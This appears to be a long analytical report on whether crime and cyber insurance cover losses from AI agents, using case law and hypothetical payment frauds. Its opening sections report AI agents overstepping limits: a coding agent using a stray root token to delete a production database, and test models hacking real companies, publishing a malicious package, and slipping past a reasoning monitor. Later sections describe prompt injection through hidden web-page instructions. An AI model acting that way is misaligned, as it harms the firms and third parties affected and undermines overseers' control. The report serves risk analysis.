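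The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* explains that the agent's credentials did not match, and that it then found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it. Hackread calls this a root token, which generally permits almost anything. Nobody had deceived the agent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than thirty hours and halted some customers' businesses, although PocketOS eventually recovered its data. So most of the damage was lost business, which ordinary theft cover excludes even after a proven theft.

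The agent overreached by looking for a credential that nobody had given it. It probably also made a mistake, since it presumably did not set out to destroy live data. A human contractor who found a colleague's keys might also have used them to get past a locked door, but would probably have paused before emptying the archive.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and the same post describes its answer as a written confession that listed the safety rules it had broken. This confession deserves much less weight than an insurer would give a bookkeeper's, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects the actual cause. Crane's account also comes from one side of a dispute, since it blames both Cursor and Railway.

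### Models that broke into real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. In each test, a model was instructed to find secret text on a fictional target's computer and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a mistake in the setup of the test environments, which were built by an outside firm (named as Irregular in Anthropic's July report on the first three incidents). The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released products.

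During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually kept going when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

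Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. For the owners of those fifteen systems, this was tampering by an AI model. Earlier in the same run, the model had tried to use credentials for online payment processors and had looked for cryptocurrency, because it needed to pay for a phone number. Had it succeeded, it would presumably have spent someone else's money to complete its task, whereas embezzlers usually steal for personal gain.

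The test instructions gave the models false information, but no fraudster deceived them. At first Anthropic mostly blamed the instructions. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. To test this, researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added signs that it had no authorisation.

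This change of mind would be awkward for an insurance investigator, because claims for employee dishonesty often depend on whether the employee stole or made a mistake. The developer changed its answer within about two months, even though it could re-run the "employee" and examine its internal workings. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they said they believed. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the setting was simulated.

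The closest human parallel may be Marvin Rice, the Pennsylvania loan officer who ignored his lending limit to rescue bad loans. Rice gained nothing and recorded his loan extensions openly. Anthropic likewise found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. But Rice could testify about his purpose, and the court could weigh his testimony alongside the bank's records. A model's own account of its purpose is such weak evidence that an investigator would have to rely on the records and on experiments such as Anthropic's.

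Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate separately. The September findings are easier to believe because they were less flattering to the company than its July explanation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems plausible for hacking, but PocketOS's agent was doing routine work when it took a credential it should have left alone.

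### Why test results are not loss frequencies

An insurer cannot work out how many losses to expect each year directly from test results. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the first three real incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. These figures are compatible because the simulation deliberately put the models in a situation that most of the 141,000 runs, which involved various models, never created. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious apart from the fourth incident.

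The wholesaler's risk depends on how often its agent is attacked, which is unknown. Suppose the agent reads 24,000 invoices a year and one in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, or 2.4 attacks a year. If 3.4% of them worked, one would succeed about every twelve years. If the wholesaler also telephoned suppliers before changing their bank details, and caught three-quarters of the successful attacks this way, it would lose money about once in forty-eight years. But the one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the true rate would change. Once fraudsters found a message that worked, they would send it to every firm they could find using the same agent, which makes these losses harder to price than embezzlement.

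The frequency of misbehavior also doesn't indicate how large the losses will be. A model that cheats in a test usually causes no financial loss, while a single successful attack on Binance cost billions. The amount depends mostly on what the agent can access, and a test environment rarely has the same passwords and payment limits as the firm that later uses the model.

Tests can also miss bad behaviour. NIST searched old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported, but warned that its search tool might have missed others. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the four incidents, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one, but still considers it an open research problem to design tests that represent how a model behaves in actual use.

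## Employee theft cover when an AI agent takes the money

The plumbing wholesaler has replaced its bookkeeper with an AI agent. One night the agent adds a new bank account to the supplier list and sends it $200,000. Company rules require a manager to approve each new account, but the payment system does not enforce this, so the agent can do both with its own login. The account belongs to a stranger, who empties it and disappears. Investigators review everything the agent had read and find no hidden instruction and no sign that any employee told it to pay. If the bookkeeper had sent the money, the company would have suspected theft and called its insurer.

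### Whether the agent counts as an employee

The Insurance Services Office form covers only theft by an "employee". Its definition has eight branches, which include interns, temporary staff and former managers who come back as consultants. All eight begin with the words "any natural person", so an AI agent meets none of them. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording in favour of the insured company, but there is very little ambiguity in "natural person".

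In February, Wells (2026) of the insurance broker WTW warned in *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime* that cover may be in question once AI fills jobs that human employees used to do. She also reported that crime insurers keep suggesting that the use of AI will not stop a company from recovering on "an otherwise covered claim". This should reassure a company whose human employee steals with the help of AI, but it does little for the wholesaler, because a theft with no human thief is not otherwise covered.

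A commercial real estate firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to fall back on a special policy, Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, told AFP in March 2026. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?*, which carried the story, does not name the firm or explain why the attempt failed, and Armilla itself sells such policies. Still, the outcome is what one would expect from the standard wording.

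For ordinary staff, the form also requires the company to pay the employee directly by salary, wages or commissions. The wholesaler pays the developer a subscription and pays the agent nothing. This problem looks less serious, because temporary and leased workers can qualify without direct pay. If the form didn't say "natural person", a policyholder could at least try to argue that an agent rented from a developer is similar to a worker leased from an agency.

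The agent quite easily meets the remaining requirement, that the wholesaler has the right to direct and control it. The wholesaler writes the agent's instructions, decides what it can access and can switch it off. The form requires only a right to control, so this holds even if the developer has more influence over how the model behaves, as an insurer could argue. Embezzlers also do things their employers never wanted, and they still count as employees.

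### Whether the agent stole anything

Even if the insurer had agreed to treat the agent as an employee, the wholesaler would still have to show an unlawful taking that deprived it of its property. It lost the $200,000, but whether the agent "took" the money is arguable. *Cargill* helps the wholesaler because the Eighth Circuit found a taking even though the employee never handled most of what her employer lost. The wholesaler's agent had more direct control than she did, since it released the payment itself.

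The word "unlawful" is harder to satisfy. The Insurance Services Office added it to the definition of theft in its 2000 edition, to emphasise that the cover is for criminal acts. The same edition dropped the older intent requirement, which helps a company whose AI agent took the money, but the new word hurts the company because theft as a crime usually requires a guilty mind. Nobody can prosecute software, so a court that applied state criminal law would probably find no theft. A court that considered what an ordinary policyholder would regard as unlawful might be more sympathetic. Even then, the insurer has a good argument that, if the agent is only software, the company made the payment with its own tool and cannot have stolen from itself.

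Policies that still use the older wording require manifest intent and an improper benefit. The stranger's $200,000 gain might count as a benefit to someone else. A court that looked only at the natural consequences of the transfer might even find intent. Other courts require knowledge or purpose, and there is no settled way to establish either in a language model.

The insurer would more likely call the payment a mistake. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for corporate buyers, considers a very similar case, in which a finance tool generates payments to the wrong beneficiary. Chubb says that whether crime insurance covers the loss "depends". It expects the dispute to be about whether the payment was fraud or error, and warns that many crime policies do not cover pure error.

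### Two exclusions that could block other routes

The company might then claim under another part of the same policy, such as the computer fraud cover, but two exclusions could bar the claim. No court appears to have applied either exclusion to an AI agent, so both sides would have to argue from their wording.

One exclusion removes cover for losses from theft or any other dishonest act by the company's employees, managers, directors, trustees or "authorized representatives". It applies to every part of the policy except the clauses that specifically cover dishonest insiders. If someone on that list falls outside the employee theft cover, the policy may therefore not cover their theft at all.

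This happened to Telamon, a telecommunications firm in Indiana, under two separate policies. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in *Telamon Corporation v. Charter Oak Fire Insurance Co* (Wood, 2017). Juanita Berry was Telamon's vice-president of major accounts and its most senior person in New York and New Jersey, and she hired and fired staff and signed contracts. Her job included removing old equipment from AT&T sites and selling it for salvage, but she kept the proceeds, which cost Telamon $5.2 million. Telamon had engaged her through her own one-woman company. Telamon's crime policy covered workers supplied by a "labor leasing firm", but the court held that Berry's company was not one because it supplied only her own services, so she did not count as an employee.

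Telamon's property policy excluded dishonest acts by authorized representatives. The court defined that term as "a person or company empowered to act on an entity's behalf", which fit Berry. Telamon argued that the exclusion applied only if she had authority for the specific activity behind the theft. The court rejected this argument and found that she had that authority anyway, because she ran the equipment programme. Neither insurer had to pay.

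Like Berry, the wholesaler's agent has valid access and real authority but is not an employee. The exclusion may still not apply to it, because it is neither a person nor a company. The exclusion also requires a dishonest act, and an insurer that had rejected the theft claim because software cannot be dishonest would look inconsistent if it then relied on the agent's dishonesty. The developer fits the term "authorized representative" better if it operates the agent as a service, but in this example the developer has done nothing dishonest.

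The other exclusion applies only to the computer fraud clause, which covers a fraudulent entry or change of data that causes money to leave the company's control without its knowledge or consent. The exclusion removes cover for entries and changes by an employee "or other person or entity with authorized access" to the computer system. The agent fits much better under the form's definition of a "computer program", a set of electronic instructions that direct how a computer operates. On that reading, the agent is part of the computer system rather than a person or entity with access to it. An insurer could argue that the agent is an "entity" because the everyday word can include almost anything, but the form generally uses it for organisations, as in its definition of a subsidiary.

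This claim would probably fail even if the exclusion did not apply, because the entry must also be fraudulent. If nobody deceived the agent and it had no dishonest purpose, it is hard to see where the fraud is, even though the form's computer fraud wording allows for events that no person committed.

A cyber policy may not help either. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that such policies often depend on terms like "unauthorized access", but an agent may already have valid credentials and permission to be in the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) makes the same point about PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database without any attacker. A cyber policy might still cover the interruption to a business like PocketOS, but the wholesaler has lost only money, so its position is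 probably worse.

### When an employee uses the agent to steal

If the wholesaler's purchasing manager tells the agent to pay $200,000 to a cousin, the claim looks much more ordinary. A human employee has committed the theft, using the agent much like a chequebook. The insurer could argue that the agent's own steps made the loss indirect, but that argument seems weak when the agent did exactly what the manager wanted. In *Cargill*, even the employer's decision to ship the grain did not break the chain of causation.

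Proving that an employee was behind the payment may be harder. If three employees share a password, the company need not show which of them stole the money. But if an AI agent, which is not an employee, uses the same password, the company has to rule the agent out or show that someone instructed it. A dishonest manager might also blame the agent. Giving the agent its own login would prevent much of this confusion. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of human approvals.

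Timing could also cause a dispute. Suppose a staff programmer plants a hidden instruction in the agent and resigns, and the payments start two months later. The form covers former employees for only thirty days after they leave. The company would argue that the programmer committed the theft by planting the instruction, while the insurer would argue that nobody took anything until the money moved.

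### Copies as new hires, repeat offenders and accomplices

Changing the definition of an employee would not be enough, because several other rules in the form depend on how people join companies and misbehave in them.

The insurer can cover new employees automatically, at no extra charge, because hiring is slow and salaries are expensive, but a company could go from three copies of an AI agent to 3,000 in an afternoon. The number of copies may be the wrong measure of risk, though, and an insurer would do better to charge for the total amount the agents can move. If all 3,000 copies share a payment limit of $200,000 a day, the insurer faces much the same risk as if three copies shared it, whereas one copy with no limit could empty the account.

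When a company merges with another, its policy automatically covers the new business for ninety days. After that, the company needs the insurer's consent and may have to pay more. A similar rule could apply when a company raises its AI agents' payment limits or moves them to a new model.

Cover for a human employee ends once the company learns of a dishonest act. If each copy of an agent is a separate employee, this rule achieves almost nothing, because the company can delete the offending copy and start an identical one with a clean record. If all the copies are one employee, discovering a single dishonest payment ends cover for all of them. The rule also applies to dishonesty in a previous job, which for a model might include its behaviour at other firms or in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that models cheated in some of its evaluations. If cheating on a test counts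 as dishonesty, a company whose risk manager knows that its model cheated might have no cover from the first day.

A more workable rule would end cover for a particular fault in a particular version, unless the company fixed the fault or restricted the agent's access within a few days of learning about it. The present rule counts what human resources knows, but few people report faulty programs there, so the new rule should probably also count what the IT department knows.

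When many copies of an agent cause losses, it may be unclear how many occurrences there were. The current form treats as one occurrence all acts by "an employee", acting alone or in collusion with other persons. Copies that independently repeat the same error are not colluding in any normal sense. Suppose a large distributor runs 1,000 copies and has the wholesaler's policy terms, a $500,000 limit and a $25,000 deductible for each occurrence.

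| Loss caused by each copy | Total loss | Insurer pays if all copies are one employee | Insurer pays if each copy is an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2 million | $500,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $50 million | $500,000 | $25 million |

The form has no annual cap on these payments, so the insurer could owe fifty times its limit if the losses were larger. The distributor could also lose $2 million and recover nothing if each loss were small. The result would also depend on whether one copy processes 1,000 invoices in turn or 1,000 copies process one each, a technical choice that has little to do with the risk. The 2000 edition defined an occurrence as all loss caused by or involving "one or more" employees. Applied to agents, that wording would probably put all the copies under one limit and one deductible.

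### Endorsements that change who is an employee

No insurer appears to have published an endorsement (an amendment to a standard policy) that adds AI agents to a crime policy's definition of an employee. The nearest thing is a slogan from ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. It announced in February 2026 that businesses could now insure the agents "just like any other employee", and Insurance Post's *AI voice agents can now be insured like employees* repeated the comparison. But ElevenLabs's example is an agent that gives a customer wrong information, not one that loses its own employer's money, and the announcement does not mention employee theft.

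PropertyCasualty360's *Fidelity Amendatory Endorsements Part I* (2024) describes eight standard endorsements that change who counts as an employee. None mentions AI, but they show that insurers will relax much of the definition for particular purposes. Some waive the requirement of direct pay by adding volunteers and unpaid officers. Another, CR 25 02, adds outside agents, in the older sense of those who act for the company, if the company names them in a schedule. Such an agent can be a firm with its own partners and staff, so even the requirement that an employee be a natural person is negotiable.

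The CR 25 02 endorsement could be a useful template for AI agents. The company chooses a limit for each agent it lists, and that limit forms part of the policy's overall limit. The endorsement treats an agent and everyone who works for it as a single employee. An AI version could list "accounts payable agent, all copies" with a limit of $250,000. All the copies would then count as one employee, so the insurer's exposure would not grow with their number.

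It would not settle whether the agent had stolen anything. CR 25 02 also never covers failures of "faithful performance", even if the policy covers them for other employees. Faithful performance cover generally pays when an employee fails to carry out their duties, whether or not they were dishonest, so it would be more useful than theft cover for most losses that an AI agent causes alone.

### Defining authority instead of intent

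A clause for AI agents would need a test that does not depend on dishonest intent, and the obvious one is whether the agent exceeded its authority. The insurer could cover money lost directly through a transfer by a listed agent if the recipient or amount fell outside written instructions in force at the time and no authorised person had approved the transfer. The wholesaler's $200,000 loss would meet this test because a manager had to approve new accounts and none did.

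The clause would have to specify written instructions because technical permissions are often wider. The wholesaler's payment system allowed the transfer, so the agent did nothing unauthorised by a technical test. But a test based on written instructions could tempt companies to write strict rules, leave them unenforced and claim on the insurance when an agent breaks them. An insurer would therefore want to compare the rules with the system's settings before selling the policy, and perhaps refuse to pay if the company had knowingly left a gap between them.

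An authority-based clause would leave some unwanted payments uninsured. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) reports an example from Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, an identity verification company. An agent with authority to make payments of up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account's owner never intended to pay. The clause would not cover this payment because the agent had the authority to make it. But covering every payment a company later regrets would turn theft insurance into insurance against bad decisions. Insurers adopted the manifest intent wording in 1976 because of a similar problem with bad loans.

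Fayyaz lists four things an insurer must establish after a disputed transaction: which agent acted, on whose authority, what permissions it had and whether it complied with them. Shufti sells a product that records this information, though Fayyaz named no insurer that uses it. Even the agent's identity can be hard to prove. According to figures Hinton cites from the security company Arkose Labs, only 2.3% of legitimate AI agent sessions carried a verified signature in the third quarter. A valid access token shows that someone presented the right credential, but a fraudster may have stolen it. So the wholesaler might be unable to prove that its own agent sent the $200,000, and if an outsider did, the claim belongs under a different part of the policy.

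## Fraud cover when an AI agent is deceived

If a stranger tricked the wholesaler's agent into paying, the claim belongs under the same parts of the crime policy that cover losses when an honest clerk believes a false email. These fraud clauses often have lower limits and stricter conditions than employee theft cover.

One old obstacle is the voluntary parting exclusion, which removes cover when a fraudster induces the company, or anyone acting on its authority, to give up property willingly. The policy can pay if a robber takes $5,000 from the wholesaler's cash drawer, but the exclusion applies if the cashier hands the money to a man posing as a courier who offers to take it to the bank. Presumably insurers reason that the cashier could have checked who he was. In the Insurance Services Office form, the exclusion applies only to the clauses on physical theft and robbery, not to the fraud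 clauses, but other policies may use it more widely. Chubb suggests asking insurers whether the exclusion would defeat a claim involving a deepfake, a realistic AI imitation of someone's voice or face.

### Three kinds of fraud cover

The form divides fraud by outsiders into three covers.

| Cover | Who must be deceived | Whom the fraudster imitates | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | False data entering, or a false change within, the company's computer system |
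| Funds transfer fraud | The company's bank | The company | An electronic message, phone call or written order to the bank |
| Fraudulent impersonation | The company | A client, a vendor or someone at the company with authority over payments | An electronic message, phone call or written request to the company |

Computer fraud cover is meant for cases where a hacker gets into the wholesaler's payment system and sends money abroad without any employee's involvement. The form excludes losses from an "employee or other person or entity" acting on a fraudulent payment instruction, so it does not pay if the hacker persuades a clerk to send the money.

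Funds transfer fraud cover applies if the hacker writes to the bank and pretends to be the wholesaler. It does not apply if a deceived clerk sends the order, because the bank has then received a genuine order from its customer. Hinshaw's *Computer Fraud and Funds Transfer Fraud Coverages Not Triggered* (2020) describes how Mississippi Silicon wired more than $1 million to hackers posing as one of its vendors. Three employees had approved both transfers, and a federal court held that neither the computer fraud cover nor the funds transfer fraud cover applied.

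Fraudulent impersonation cover, which many insurers call social engineering cover, is meant for cases where a clerk is deceived by a fake request to change a client's or vendor's bank details, or by a fake order to pay. The fraudster must impersonate a real person or business. A vendor, for example, must have supplied the company under a written agreement, so an invoice from an invented supplier does not qualify.

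This cover is narrower than it looks because it has a call-back condition. Before any money moves, the company must make a reasonable effort to verify the request by some means other than email, and must record the result at the time. A company that reaches the real vendor will usually learn that the request is fake and lose nothing, so the insurance is mostly useful when the verification goes wrong, perhaps because someone at the vendor confirms the new account without checking it.

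The limits are often low as well. The insurance broker Lion Specialty's newsletter *your crime bond probably won't cover your next email fraud loss* says social engineering cover typically stops at $250,000 unless the buyer pushes for more. Insurers call this a sublimit, a lower limit for one kind of loss within a larger policy. Law360's *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits* makes a similar point about an indictment that accuses scammers of using deepfakes of executives in a scheme to defraud companies of at least $129 million.

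Victims therefore have a strong reason to claim under computer fraud cover if its limit is higher. SJ Computers did so after someone posing as a known vendor sent its purchasing manager invoices with new bank details. A Minnesota court rejected the claim, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss*. Bloomberg Law's *Hartford Insurer Beats RV Company's Appeal Over Transfer Fraud* (2026) reports that in June 2026, a recreational vehicle company that had paid a fake building contractor also did not recover its entire loss under a crime policy.

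### How courts read "directly"

The fraud clauses, like employee theft cover, require the loss to result "directly" from the fraud. When a deceived employee makes the payment, the insurer can argue that the employee's decision caused the loss and that the computer was incidental. Foggan and Corrao (2018), in *Can Human Error Really Constitute Insured Computer Fraud*, called the disagreement over such claims a circuit split, meaning federal appeals courts in different regions had ruled inconsistently.

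In *Apache* (2016), a caller posing as a vendor asked an oil company to change the vendor's bank details. Staff wanted a formal letter, so the fraudsters emailed one from a lookalike address. An employee then checked the request by calling the number on the letter, which the fraudsters had supplied. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer because the email was only one part of a longer scheme and the company had authorised the payments itself. A trial judge in Georgia later relied on *Apache*. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms No Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision of Insurance Policy* quotes the judge's warning that a looser reading would turn computer fraud cover into general fraud cover. The worry is reasonable because almost every modern fraud involves a computer.

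Two appeals courts instead ruled for policyholders in July 2018. Medidata, a software company, had wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails with code that made them appear to come from its president. The Second Circuit found that the fraudsters had tampered with data in the email system, and that the employees' part in the transfer did not break the chain of causation. A week later, the Sixth Circuit ruled for American Tooling, a Michigan manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to someone posing as a Chinese supplier. According to Sugarman Rogers' *Email Spoofing Scam*, the trial judge had ruled for the insurer, partly because the company had not confirmed the new bank details, and had read the policy as essentially limited to hacking. The appeals court treated the employees' internal steps as consequences of the fraudulent email and found that the loss occurred when the company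 sent the money.

Differences in wording explain only some of this. Medidata's policy referred to false entries and changes of data. Apache's and American Tooling's policies both referred to using a computer to cause a transfer, yet the two companies got opposite results. Under the current Insurance Services Office form, all three companies would probably have to rely on impersonation cover, because their employees acted on fraudulent instructions.

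The insurer's argument in *Apache* is weaker when an AI agent makes the payment, because the agent can read an email and send the money with no human decision in between. But a court might still find that the loss was not direct.

### The phone system that redeemed vouchers thirteen times

The closest precedent for a deceived AI agent may be the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Interactive Communications International, Inc., et al v. Great American Insurance Company* (2018). Interactive Communications (InComm) sold vouchers called "chits" in shops such as CVS. To load a chit's value onto a debit card, the customer called a toll-free number and entered the card number and the chit's PIN. Eight computers handled the calls.

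Fraudsters discovered that they could reuse a chit by making two calls at once to redeem it. One call credited the card, while the other returned the chit to its unused state. Between November 2013 and May 2014, the system processed 25,553 fraudulent redemptions of 1,988 chits, about thirteen per chit, and InComm lost $11.4 million. The lawsuit concerned the $10.7 million that went onto cards issued by one bank, Bancorp.

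InComm's policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The trial judge decided that the callers had used telephones, not computers, and noted that they might not have known a computer was answering. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed, holding that the callers had used InComm's computers by manipulating them over the phone, and that the policy did not require them to know they were using a computer. This part of the decision helps companies with AI agents, because a fraudster who sends an agent a doctored invoice also uses the company's computer to get paid, even without logging in.

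InComm still lost the case, because the court held that a direct result must follow "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption". It divided the typical fraud into four steps:

1. The fraudster redeemed a chit again, and the card gained spending power, but none of InComm's money moved.
2. InComm sent matching funds to an account at Bancorp, usually within 24 hours.
3. The cardholder bought something.
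4. Bancorp used the money in the account to pay the shop.

InComm argued that it lost the money at the second step. The court placed the loss at the fourth, because InComm could still stop the payment until then. InComm had done so once by blocking cards linked to $1.9 million of duplicate redemptions, and that money was still in the account. Several people had to act between the first step and the last, which could be days or even years apart.

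The court acknowledged in a footnote that a cardholder could have spent the money almost immediately, before InComm sent anything to Bancorp. That possibility weakens the court's reasoning, but InComm had not argued its case on that basis, so the court did not pursue it. The opinion is also unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

If the wholesaler's agent orders an irreversible bank transfer seconds after reading a fraudulent message, the loss is probably direct even by this strict test. Suppose instead that, as a sensible precaution, the agent queues payments until the next morning so that a clerk can cancel any that look wrong. The insurer could then argue that the loss happened hours later and that the clerk's failure to act came between the fraud and the loss. InComm's success in stopping $1.9 million became evidence against it. A policy for AI agents should state that a waiting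 period or human review does not make a loss indirect, or it will discourage the controls that insurers want.

The same court ruled for a policyholder the following year in another case under Georgia law, in which a fraudulent email prompted a wire transfer (Simpson Thacher, *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Crime Policy Covers Email Phishing Scheme*, 2019). The judges thought the only reasonable conclusion was that the loss resulted directly from the fraudulent instruction.

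### The Illinois receiver and its two policies

The Illinois Office of the Special Deputy Receiver manages the estates of failed insurance companies. It had two policies that mentioned computer fraud, but the known payments covered only a small part of its loss from an email fraud. Its *Brief and Required Short Appendix of Appellant* (2025) describes how fraudsters obtained the chief financial officer's email password through a fake login page in June 2021. They changed his inbox settings to hide their activity and, writing as him, told two colleagues in the finance department to make eight wire transfers. The office sent $6,849,228 and recovered $2,870,500, which left it almost $4 million short.

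Its first policy, a financial institution bond from Hartford, paid nothing. One part of the bond covered computer systems fraud and another covered email fraud. In its brief, Hartford Fire Insurance Company (2026) said the email part paid at most $250,000, applied only if the fraudster imitated a customer, and required verification of transfers above $50,000. The bond excluded any other loss from relying on a fraudulent instruction "sent to the Insured through electronic mail". In March 2025 a federal judge applied this exclusion to the whole bond, including the computer fraud part.

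The office appealed, arguing that the emails had travelled within the company and so had not been sent *to* it. It also pointed out that, on the judge's reading, the exclusion would not have applied if the thief had used internal chat or left a printed note near the controllers' desks. The Seventh Circuit ruled for Hartford on June 18, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Receiver Loses Bid to Revive Phishing Coverage Dispute* (2026). Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered* explains that the exclusion depended on who received the emails, and employees of the insured office had.

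The other policy was cyber insurance from HSB, which paid $250,000 under its social engineering sublimit, according to Lion Specialty. The office wanted more under the policy's computer fraud clause, which covered fraudulent or unauthorised "input" of data by outsiders. HSB replied that the employees' decisions had caused the loss. Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses* (2025) reports that the judge refused to dismiss this claim. She reasoned that sending an email requires the input of data and that each wire was a direct response to an email. She also found that fewer steps and less time separated the hacking from the loss than in the cases HSB cited.

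That ruling only allowed the claim to continue. The court permanently dismissed the claims against HSB in July 2025 without deciding whether the clause applied. Such dismissals often follow a settlement, so HSB may have paid more than $250,000. If it did not, the two policies together covered about 6% of the loss left after the recoveries.

The exclusion in the Hartford wording would probably apply if a fraudster hid an instruction to an AI agent in an emailed invoice. The exclusion would not apply if the agent found the same instruction on a web page, because nobody would have sent it by email. The company would still have to show that the computer fraud part covered the loss, which Hartford disputed even for the hacked account.

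### One $200,000 loss in three versions

A specialist at the insurance broker HUB said in *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage* (Snape, 2026) that who transfers the money and how a company verifies the request can both affect a claim. Suppose the wholesaler is insured under the standard form, with a $500,000 limit for computer and funds transfer fraud, a $250,000 limit for impersonation and a $25,000 deductible. It loses $200,000 to a criminal and recovers none of it.

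| What happened | Most promising cover | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk believes a fake vendor email | Impersonation | $175,000 if the clerk made and recorded a proper check, otherwise nothing |
| An AI agent acts on the same email | Impersonation | Probably the same, but untested |
| An AI agent obeys a hidden instruction on a web page | Computer fraud | $175,000 or nothing, depending on disputed wording |

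**The clerk and the email.** The wholesaler owes $200,000 to a valve maker it has a written contract with. The clerk receives an email that seems to come from the valve maker, giving a new bank account, and sends the money there. Impersonation cover is meant for this kind of loss. If the clerk first rang the number on file, received a mistaken confirmation and made a note of the call, the insurer should pay. A clerk who rang a number given in the email, as Apache's employee rang the number on the letter, would find it harder to prove a reasonable effort to verify the change.

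If an AI agent changes a supplier's bank details because of a fraudulent email and then pays, cover under the clause depends on whether "you", meaning the company, acted in "good faith reliance" on the request. Software does not have good faith in the ordinary sense, but a company always acts through someone or something else, and the phrase is probably meant mainly to exclude companies that knew or suspected that the request was false. An insurer could also argue that reliance requires belief, which is hard to establish in a language model. The company could respond with the agent's log, if it showed that the agent had matched the sender to the supplier list and changed the account for that reason. A court would probably accept this, though none seems to have considered the question.

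The insurer also has a tactical reason not to argue that the agent's payment was not an act of the company. If that argument succeeded, impersonation cover would fail, but the exclusion for any "person or entity" that acts on a fraudulent instruction might not apply either, since the agent is software. The company could then try to claim under the computer fraud clause, which has twice the limit and no call-back condition. The insurer would still have other defences, including an exclusion for property given up in a purchase. The insurer would usually do better to accept that the company acted through its agent and then ask whether anyone verified the request.

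Older exclusions may be even less suited to agents. Locke Lord's *Testing the Limits* (2018) describes a company that manually changed a vendor's bank details after a fraudulent email. The company lost its claim because the policy excluded data input by "a natural person" with authority to enter the computer system. The words "natural person" keep an AI agent out of employee theft cover, but in this exclusion they could help a company whose agent entered the data, because the agent is not a natural person.

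The call-back condition does not require a human to do the checking, so an agent that could make phone calls might satisfy it, and would probably keep better records than a clerk. Consulting a second agent at the wholesaler would not be enough, because an internal check has to involve an "authorized person", which the form defines as an employee, director or similar insider. Read literally, the condition applies to every instruction to pay, including routine ones. If the wholesaler received 24,000 invoices a year and checked each with a five-minute call, the calls would take 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. Automation would make them much cheaper for the wholesaler, though its suppliers might get tired of answering them.

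**The agent and the web page.** In the last version, the agent visits a website to compare the prices of pipe fittings. The page contains invisible instructions for any payment software to send $200,000 to a certain account, and the agent follows them. Whoever wrote the instructions does not impersonate anyone.

The form defines a "transfer instruction" as an electronic or written instruction to pay that the company receives. The hidden text arguably fits, although the insurer could object that the wholesaler never "received" a page addressed to nobody in particular. The wholesaler would probably lose under the impersonation clause anyway, because the instruction must appear to come from a client, a vendor or an authorised person. The claim would have been stronger if the attacker had added the words "from the finance director". It is strange for cover to depend on whether the criminal forged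 a name, but the Illinois case shows that courts will enforce distinctions of this kind.

That leaves computer fraud, which requires a fraudulent entry or change of data in the company's system. The form defines electronic data to include information transmitted to software, which is broad enough to cover a web page. The company could also cite the Illinois judge's view that sending an email involves the input of data. But here the attacker put the text on a stranger's website and the agent fetched it, so an insurer could argue that the attacker, unlike someone who sends an email, never entered anything into the company's system. The company would answer that the attacker put the text there so that agents would load it.

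The payment must also have happened without the company's knowledge or consent. Nobody at the wholesaler knew about it. The insurer might argue that the company consented in advance by giving the agent power to pay, but that argument goes too far, because it would defeat almost any claim involving an automated payment system.

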